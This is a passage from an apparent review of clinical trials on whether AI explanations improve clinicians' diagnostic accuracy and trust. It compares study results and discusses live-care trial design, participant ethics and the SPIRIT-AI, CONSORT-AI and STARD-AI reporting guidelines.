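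With the AI's help, each scorer marked about 13 more true arousals and 34 more false ones. The AI brought scorers closer to the labels it was trained on, which is an improvement only if those labels are right. That is hard to establish here because the experts agreed with one another only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the transparent version with minor changes or none, although it took longer to use.

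### Annotated brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised crossover trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions, or with AI predictions and annotated scans. The AI was wrong on 20% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* appears to describe the same trial, with participants from ten countries.

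This design has the answer-only condition that many trials lack, but the main accuracy result that Yesil reports compares correct, annotated AI advice with no AI. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with that advice (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a scan that unaided clinicians diagnose correctly 80% of the time, this would raise accuracy to 88%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the annotations, and it excludes the cases where the AI was wrong.

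In Yesil's one direct comparison with plain predictions, clinicians rated the annotated version as more useful by 0.12 points (0.04 to 0.20). The sleep scorers' results show that users can prefer an explanation whether or not it improves their diagnoses.

The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct AI advice than by accepting incorrect advice. This may be partly because the AI was right on 40 of the 50 scans, which gave clinicians four times as many chances to under-rely as to over-rely. Clinicians who rejected 10% of its correct advice and accepted 30% of its incorrect advice would lose four cases to under-reliance and three to over-reliance. If the AI were right on only 25 scans, the same rates would lose them 2.5 cases to under-reliance and 7.5 to over-reliance. The finding may therefore not hold for a less accurate AI.

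### Explanations and wrong answers

Trials that directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI suggestions have had discouraging results. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) studied how 92 radiologists used AI suggestions when reading mammograms. The radiologists made 2,760 decisions, which makes this one of the larger experiments on the question. According to Ud Din and colleagues, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical details. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so a real AI's heat maps might perform differently.

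An explanation of a wrong answer can help clinicians only if they examine it. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eye movements while they considered safe and unsafe AI recommendations. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Either the physicians had not noticed anything wrong, or they did not use the explanations to settle their doubts.

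Clinicians' own reports are a poor substitute for tests like these. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them. A doctor who misreads a heat map may sincerely call it helpful.

### The direct comparisons side by side

The table lists ten comparisons between AI answers with an explanation and AI answers alone. Effects are in percentage points of accuracy unless the table gives another unit, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The intervals for Rezaeian, Gaube and the 2025 melanoma study are approximate because they come from published P values or averages. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

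| Study and explanation | Design | Clinicians | Wrong AI answers | Effect of the AI answer | Further effect of the explanation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: heat map | Fixed order | 35 | – | +5.2 | +0.8, not significant | – |
| Rezaeian and colleagues: tumour location | Fixed order | 28 | About 19% in testing | Positive | −7.3 (−12 to −2) | No clear change |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024: text and heat map | Fixed order | 116 | About 20% in testing | +6.1 | +0.9, not significant | Rose |
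| Chanda and colleagues, 2025: text and heat map | Fixed order | 76 | – | – | +2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) | – |
| Nicolson and colleagues: prototypes | Fixed order | 10 | – | Error 7.8 days lower | Error 1.4 days lower (4.5 lower to 1.7 higher) | No clear change |
| Jabbour and colleagues: heat map | Parallel groups | 457 | – | Standard model +2.9, biased model −11.3 | Standard +1.5, biased +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) | – |
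| Spitzer and colleagues: step-by-step reasoning | Parallel groups | 47 | 20% with reasoning, 25% without | +5.0 | +7.2 (0.3 to 14.2) | – |
| Xu and colleagues: written reasons | Parallel groups | 153 across four displays | 21% | +25.8 | −8.1 (−20.7 to 4.4) | – |
| Gaube and colleagues: arrows | Case by case | 117 non-radiologists, 106 radiologists | None | – | Non-radiologists +5.7 (0.2 to 11.2), radiologists +3.4 (−0.9 to 7.7) | No clear change |
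| *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*: confidence scores and influential signals | Crossover, one recording per condition | 8 | – | Depends on the reference standard | About 30% better when used as a check | – |

The clearest pattern is that the AI's answer usually improves clinicians' performance more than the explanation does. The answer accounts for about 87% of the total gain in both Jin's study and the 2024 melanoma study, about 85% of the reduction in error in the foetal-age study, and about two-thirds of the gain with Jabbour's standard model. Spitzer's trial is the exception, but in that trial GPT-4's answers were also better when it gave its reasoning.

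Of the accuracy differences reported with confidence intervals, three gains and one loss are statistically significant. Each has a plausible cause other than the explanations. Order effects could explain both the loss in Rezaeian's study and the 2.8-point gain in the 2025 melanoma study, and better AI answers could explain much of the gain in Spitzer's. In Gaube's study the advice was always correct, so arrows that only made physicians more likely to follow it would also have made them more accurate.

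These weaknesses don't show that explanations are useless. Every interval for a change in percentage accuracy, except Rezaeian's, includes a gain of three points. Three more correct diagnoses per 100 patients would be worth having if the explanation took little time. Several intervals also include a loss of three points or nearly that.

The evidence makes very large benefits from visual explanations unlikely. The upper limits on the benefit are 5.0 points in the 2025 melanoma study, 7.2 with the biased model in Jabbour's study, and 7.7 for radiologists in Gaube's study, though 11.2 for non-radiologists. Results for written explanations are much less certain, ranging from a possible 14-point gain in Spitzer's study to a possible 21-point loss in Xu's.

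Trust rose in only one of the four studies with a trust result, compared with 24 of 33 in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. Four studies are too few to show whether explanations raise trust, and a modest rise could have gone undetected in the three without a clear change. But the contrast is a reason to doubt that explanations reliably make clinicians trust an AI more than its answer alone does.

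### How old are the AI models?

Most of these studies tested systems trained for a single task. Rezaeian's AI was trained on a public set of 780 ultrasound images. The sleep-scoring AI is a modified version of DeepSleep, which won a competition in 2018. Spitzer and Xu used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to write their explanations, and both models are several generations older than the GPT-5.2 used in Liu and Wu's trial.

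If an explanation makes clinicians more likely to follow the AI, it becomes more useful as the AI becomes more accurate. Results reported separately for correct and incorrect AI answers can therefore still apply after the model is replaced, while a single figure for overall accuracy may not.

Clinicians may also respond differently to newer language models, because these models may give more convincing reasons for wrong answers and clinicians can question them. Physicians could do so in Everett and colleagues' trial, but Spitzer and Xu gave participants fixed text. A radiologist who can ask why the AI ruled out an infection might find a mistake they would have missed in fixed text, or might get a persuasive defence of it. None of the ten comparisons tests which is more likely.

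## Do results from test cases hold in the clinic, and what must be reported?

Most trials of AI explanations ask clinicians to judge past or invented cases in an office or at home. At work, they are short of time, can examine the patient and can ignore the AI. These differences matter only if they change the gap between the explanation arm and the answer-only arm. If a quiet office makes clinicians three percentage points more accurate in both arms, the estimated effect of the explanation stays the same.

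| What a vignette study removes | How this could bias the results | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Overstates how many clinicians read the explanation, and so its benefits and harms | Evidence about use of an AI, not about accuracy |
| Consequences for a patient | Overstates over-reliance, if clinicians check less carefully when nobody can be hurt | Conjecture, with indirect evidence |
| Contact with the patient | Overstates over-reliance, because clinicians lack information that would expose AI errors | Clinicians' opinions |
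| Further tests | Overstates the harm of a wrong first diagnosis, which a later test might correct | Conjecture |
| Freedom to ignore the AI | Overstates the explanation's effects, good and bad | Evidence about use of an AI |
| Months of experience | Could bias trust either way, since clinicians may learn the AI's weaknesses or stop checking it | Mostly conjecture |

The best evidence is about how often doctors use AI in the clinic. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would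 open it for about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline during shifts to fatigue, but more crowded hours or a different mix of patients could produce the same pattern. Poor advice is an unlikely reason, because expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. The figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how often doctors who opened it would read an explanation.

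Vignette studies can keep some of the freedom clinicians have in practice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians chose whether to consult the AI.

The evidence on consequences is indirect. In Liu and Wu's trial, accuracy varied with what physicians were told about responsibility for errors, so real responsibility might matter too. On patient contact, a resident interviewed in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the AI can't see swelling or subtle changes in a patient's mental state. Experience alone may not correct misplaced trust, since the physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues still believed uninformative AI labels after 60 patients.

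### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial shows how much a vignette study can leave unanswered. *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (MedPage Today, 2026) reports that Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified for medical use in the European Union. According to the copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except language models. The results are from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

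| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before using the resource | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after using it | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Any of three diagnoses correct, after using it | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an 11-point before-and-after gain for physicians using the software, but physicians using conventional resources gained just as much. Without this control group, the investigators might have credited the software with the improvement.

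Confidence likewise rose in both groups. Average confidence among physicians using the software rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy, but Yesil Science reports no significant difference from the control group. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI makes physicians more overconfident than a search engine does.

It also doesn't rule out that the software can improve accuracy. The percentages match 42 correct first diagnoses out of 126 with the software and 42 out of 120 without it. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 points worse with the software to 10 points better. The software's first choice was right only 33.3% of the time, so following it could hardly have helped much on these cases.

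The time saving is large, but it may not carry over to a clinic. Each vignette gave the patient's history in a few lines. At work, a doctor has to take that history, enter it into the software and check the answer against the patient. Other vignette trials have found the opposite effect on time. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with a language model were more accurate but took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for a control group. Several of the same researchers worked on both trials.

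Neither trial isolates the effect of explanations, because neither had an answer-only arm.

### What 16 clinicians can show

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, a system already in use in three hospital departments in China. It predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year, or the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The display includes a chart of the patient's risk over time, a ranked list of risk factors and a written summary from a language model.

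The 16 participants included two nurses, two students and an intern. They worked in a quiet office rather than on a ward. Each judged ten past cases from their own specialty, five with AICare and five without, in random order.

| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (8 participants) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |

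The ten-point gain in accuracy is four more correct answers out of 40. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 points worse with AICare to 30 points better. The rise in the clinicians' confidence is better supported, but a study this size can't show whether it was justified.

The paper lists five deaths for that hospital, but the AI's published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity on the ten cases are possible only if three of the ten patients died. If three is correct, a clinician who called every patient low-risk would have been 70% accurate, almost the same as the clinicians using AICare.

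The rise in confidence and the fall in workload may not come from the AI. Without AICare, participants read a static summary of the record, while AICare showed interactive charts of the patient's test results. One resident said that seeing a drop in haemoglobin on the chart helped her connect it to events such as bleeding. A chart without AI would have shown the same drop. A fair comparison would include the charts in both conditions and add the risk prediction and the reasons for it separately.

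Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians challenged the AI's reasoning while juniors relied on it. Their main evidence is how often participants hovered over the risk curve, paged through the risk factors and switched between views to compare them. Only three juniors were included in this analysis, and the published staff list implies that they were one resident and two nurses with more than ten years of experience, so the difference could reflect profession rather than seniority.

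Small studies are much better at finding faults in a display. One chief physician noticed that AICare's written summary flagged a digestive disease when the patient's record showed none. Others found the risk chart too cluttered to read. Developers can fix such problems before a larger trial. But participants rated their trust in AICare only once, after all ten cases, so the study can't show whether trust was higher when the AI was right.

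### Randomising in live care

A trial in live care can assign explanations by patient, clinician or site. In each case, the comparison group should get the same AI answers without the explanations.

| Who or what is randomised | Risk of contamination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | High, because each clinician works with and without explanations | Few extra participants, but the effect may look too small |
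| Clinicians | Moderate, because colleagues talk, share screens and hand over patients | Needs many clinicians |
| Sites | Low, unless staff move between hospitals | Needs many hospitals, which differ in patients and staff |

Contamination occurs when the comparison group benefits from the explanations, for instance when clinicians learn about the AI from explanations shown for some patients and apply that knowledge to patients for whom the software hides them. If contamination halves the measured effect, the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect the effect.

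Randomising clinicians suits departments where each doctor reads her own list of scans. Randomising sites is better where teams discuss every patient, as in intensive care, but it requires several sites in each condition. In the emergency department study, one unit had SHAKED and a parallel unit did not. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both, but with only one unit per condition, the study couldn't separate the system's effect from other differences between the units, however many patients it included.

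Hospitals often want every site to get the explanation eventually. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start with the answer only, then add the explanation in a randomised order. With four hospitals and five quarters, for example, one more hospital would add the explanation at the start of each quarter from the second onwards.

| Hospital | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
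|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation |
| B | Answer | Answer | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation |
| C | Answer | Answer | Answer | Explanation | Explanation |
| D | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Explanation |

On average, the explanation periods fall two quarters later than the answer-only periods. If accuracy is already rising by one point per quarter, a simple comparison will show a two-point benefit even if the explanation has no effect. The analysis should therefore compare hospitals within the same quarter. This example uses four hospitals to illustrate the design, but a reliable trial would need more.

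### When clinicians can skip the explanation

If clinicians can choose whether to open the explanation, the main analysis should include every patient in the arm they were assigned to. Suppose clinicians open it for 40% of patients, and it raises accuracy by five percentage points for those patients. Accuracy across the whole explanation arm then rises by two points, which is the gain a hospital can expect if its clinicians behave the same way. Detecting a two-point gain takes about six times as many patients as detecting a five-point gain.

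Comparing patients for whom clinicians opened the explanation with those for whom they didn't would be misleading, because clinicians may open it mostly for difficult cases. If they are right on 70% of those cases and 90% of the rest, the explanation will seem to do harm even if it helps.

A better estimate of the effect on cases where clinicians open the explanation is

effect where opened = effect in the whole arm / share of patients for whom clinicians opened it

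In the example, this is 2 / 0.4, or five points. This estimate assumes that the explanation has no effect when clinicians don't open it, and that nobody in the answer-only arm sees it. The confidence interval must also be divided by 0.4, which makes it 2.5 times as wide.

The software should log when each clinician opens the explanation, how long it stays open, and whether she has already recorded a diagnosis. A clinician may open the explanation without reading it, but investigators can check whether clinicians open it more often, or keep it open longer, when the AI is wrong.

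### Patients whose true diagnosis is unknown

Investigators in a reader study know the true diagnosis of every case, but in live care doctors biopsy only the moles that worry them, and the AI's explanation may change which moles worry them. In this invented example, each arm has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have melanoma.

| | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas biopsied | 80 | 70 |
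| Harmless moles biopsied | 180 | 90 |
| Share of biopsies that find melanoma | 31% | 44% |
| Melanomas missed | 20 | 30 |

Investigators who looked only at biopsied patients would see that a higher share of suspicions were correct with the explanation and conclude that it helped. They wouldn't see the ten extra missed melanomas, because nobody biopsied those moles.

Randomisation partly solves this problem. With enough patients, both arms should contain about the same number of melanomas, so investigators can compare the number found per 1,000 patients. Finding 70 instead of 80 means that sensitivity fell by an eighth, even though nobody knows how many melanomas clinicians missed in each arm.

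To estimate sensitivity itself, researchers have to follow up the patients who were not investigated, for example with repeat photographs or a cancer registry. Follow-up should be the same in both arms and long enough for missed disease to appear, but not so long that it picks up many cancers that developed later. Experts can also review a random sample of these patients. If they review 10%, each missed melanoma they find counts as ten in the estimate, so the estimate will be rough unless the sample is large.

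### Trust over months and after updates

Before a live trial, investigators can run the AI on incoming patients without showing its answers to clinicians. This measures its accuracy in that hospital, which may differ from the developer's figure. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reports areas under the ROC curve between 0.72 and 0.90 for one common type of model in emergency departments, depending on the task and the data.

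Each week, investigators can then ask clinicians to estimate how likely each of a few randomly chosen AI answers is to be correct. Logs can track reliance continuously, but the true diagnosis may take months to confirm, and AI errors may be rare. Investigators can find out sooner whether clinicians still catch mistakes by testing them each month on a few new cases, including some with AI errors.

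Average trust ratings can mislead if clinicians who stop using the system also stop rating it. Suppose five clinicians rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and five rate it at 2, for an average of 3. If the five who gave the lower rating stop using the system and rating it, the average rises to 4 although nobody has changed their mind. Investigators should collect ratings from every clinician, including those who no longer use the AI, and report usage alongside trust.

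The simplest way to handle model updates is to postpone them until the trial ends. A hospital using a language model over the internet needs the vendor's agreement to keep the same version available. If an update can't wait, for instance because it fixes a safety problem, every arm should get it at the same time, and the log should record which version produced each answer. In a stepped-wedge trial, a version introduced halfway through is used mostly in the explanation periods, which is another reason to compare hospitals within the same quarter.

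An update also lets investigators test calibration. Suppose a new version of the AI is less accurate on scans from one type of machine, and its accuracy on them drops from 90% to 70%. If clinicians' average rating of its answers on those scans falls from 85% to 83% in the answer-only arm and from 85% to 74% in the explanation arm, the explanation has helped them notice the decline. Investigators should also record how many weeks the ratings take to fall, because patients are at risk until clinicians adjust. Investigators should not introduce a worse version on purpose.

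### The ethics of wrong advice

Deliberately wrong advice and placebo explanations are acceptable only with test cases. Live trials have to rely on the errors the AI makes on its own, and they need an independent committee that can stop the trial if patients in one arm do worse.

Trials that use test cases can still harm participants. A junior doctor who accepts a fluent but false argument may use it on a real patient the next day. Before the first case, investigators should describe the AI's accuracy honestly and tell participants that some of its advice may be wrong, without saying which. A false claim that the AI matches experts would encourage over-reliance, and the trial would then measure the effect of the claim as well as the explanation.

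Investigators should debrief participants as soon as they finish, listing each case in which the AI's advice was wrong, along with the correct diagnosis and the flaw in the explanation. If investigators worry that participants will tell colleagues who haven't started, they can ask participants to keep the cases confidential, but they shouldn't delay the corrections to protect the trial. They also shouldn't share clinicians' individual scores with their employers, since a poor score on a set full of AI errors is weak evidence of everyday competence.

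### Reporting guidelines

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are two of four guidelines that cover different kinds of study. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial protocols. Liu and colleagues developed CONSORT-AI in parallel, for reports of finished trials. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* counts 15 AI-specific items in SPIRIT-AI and 14 in CONSORT-AI.

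| Guideline | Kind of study | What it asks investigators to describe |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Protocol for a trial | AI version, handling of input data, how people interact with the AI, plans for analysing its errors, access to the AI or its code |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Report of a randomised trial | The same matters, as they happened in the trial |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale evaluation in live care | Performance in the clinic, safety, human factors, changes to the AI |
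| STARD-AI (2025) | Study of diagnostic accuracy | At least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, the AI's intended use and its place in the workflow |

The emergency department study was a DECIDE-AI study. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is useful for reporting how accurate the AI is by itself. A randomised trial of explanations needs SPIRIT-AI for its protocol and CONSORT-AI for its results.

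The general guidelines, SPIRIT and CONSORT, were both updated in 2025. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* added a section on open science and an item on involving patients and the public, and put more emphasis on harms and on describing the intervention and its comparator. The AI extensions date from 2020, and *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) still refers to that version of CONSORT-AI. Investigators should therefore use the 2025 statements for the general items and the 2020 extensions for the AI items, and check for newer versions before they register a trial.

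Many trials omit information that the AI guidelines recommend reporting. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* examined 35 trials and found consistent gaps in how they reported the input data, the analysis of the AI's errors, and whether others can access the AI or its code. The missing error analysis matters most for a trial of explanations, because readers can't judge trust calibration without knowing when the AI was wrong.

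### A protocol checklist

| Item | What the protocol should state |
|---|---|
| Registration | Arms, outcomes, sample size, exclusions and planned subgroups, registered before the first participant joins |
| Primary outcome for accuracy | One measure, such as balanced accuracy, compared between the explanation and answer-only arms |
| Primary outcome for trust calibration | One measure, such as the change in the gap between agreement with right and wrong AI answers |
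| Rule for success | Whether both primary outcomes must improve, or how the analysis corrects for testing two |
| Cases or patients | How investigators select them, how often the AI is wrong, and who sets the reference standard without seeing the AI's output |
| Frozen AI | Model name, version, settings and full prompts, with a rule for unavoidable updates |
| Archived explanations | A copy of every explanation exactly as clinicians saw it, linked to the case and the AI answer |
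| Information for participants | The AI's accuracy, in the same words in every arm that sees its answers, and a warning if the test cases are not typical |
| Logs | Diagnoses, times, AI answers shown and explanations opened |
| Analysis | Clinicians analysed in their assigned arms, with clustering by clinician and case, and separate results for right and wrong AI answers |
| Safety in live care | Who monitors harm, and what result would stop the trial |
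| Debriefing | When participants learn which advice was deliberately wrong, and how investigators correct it |
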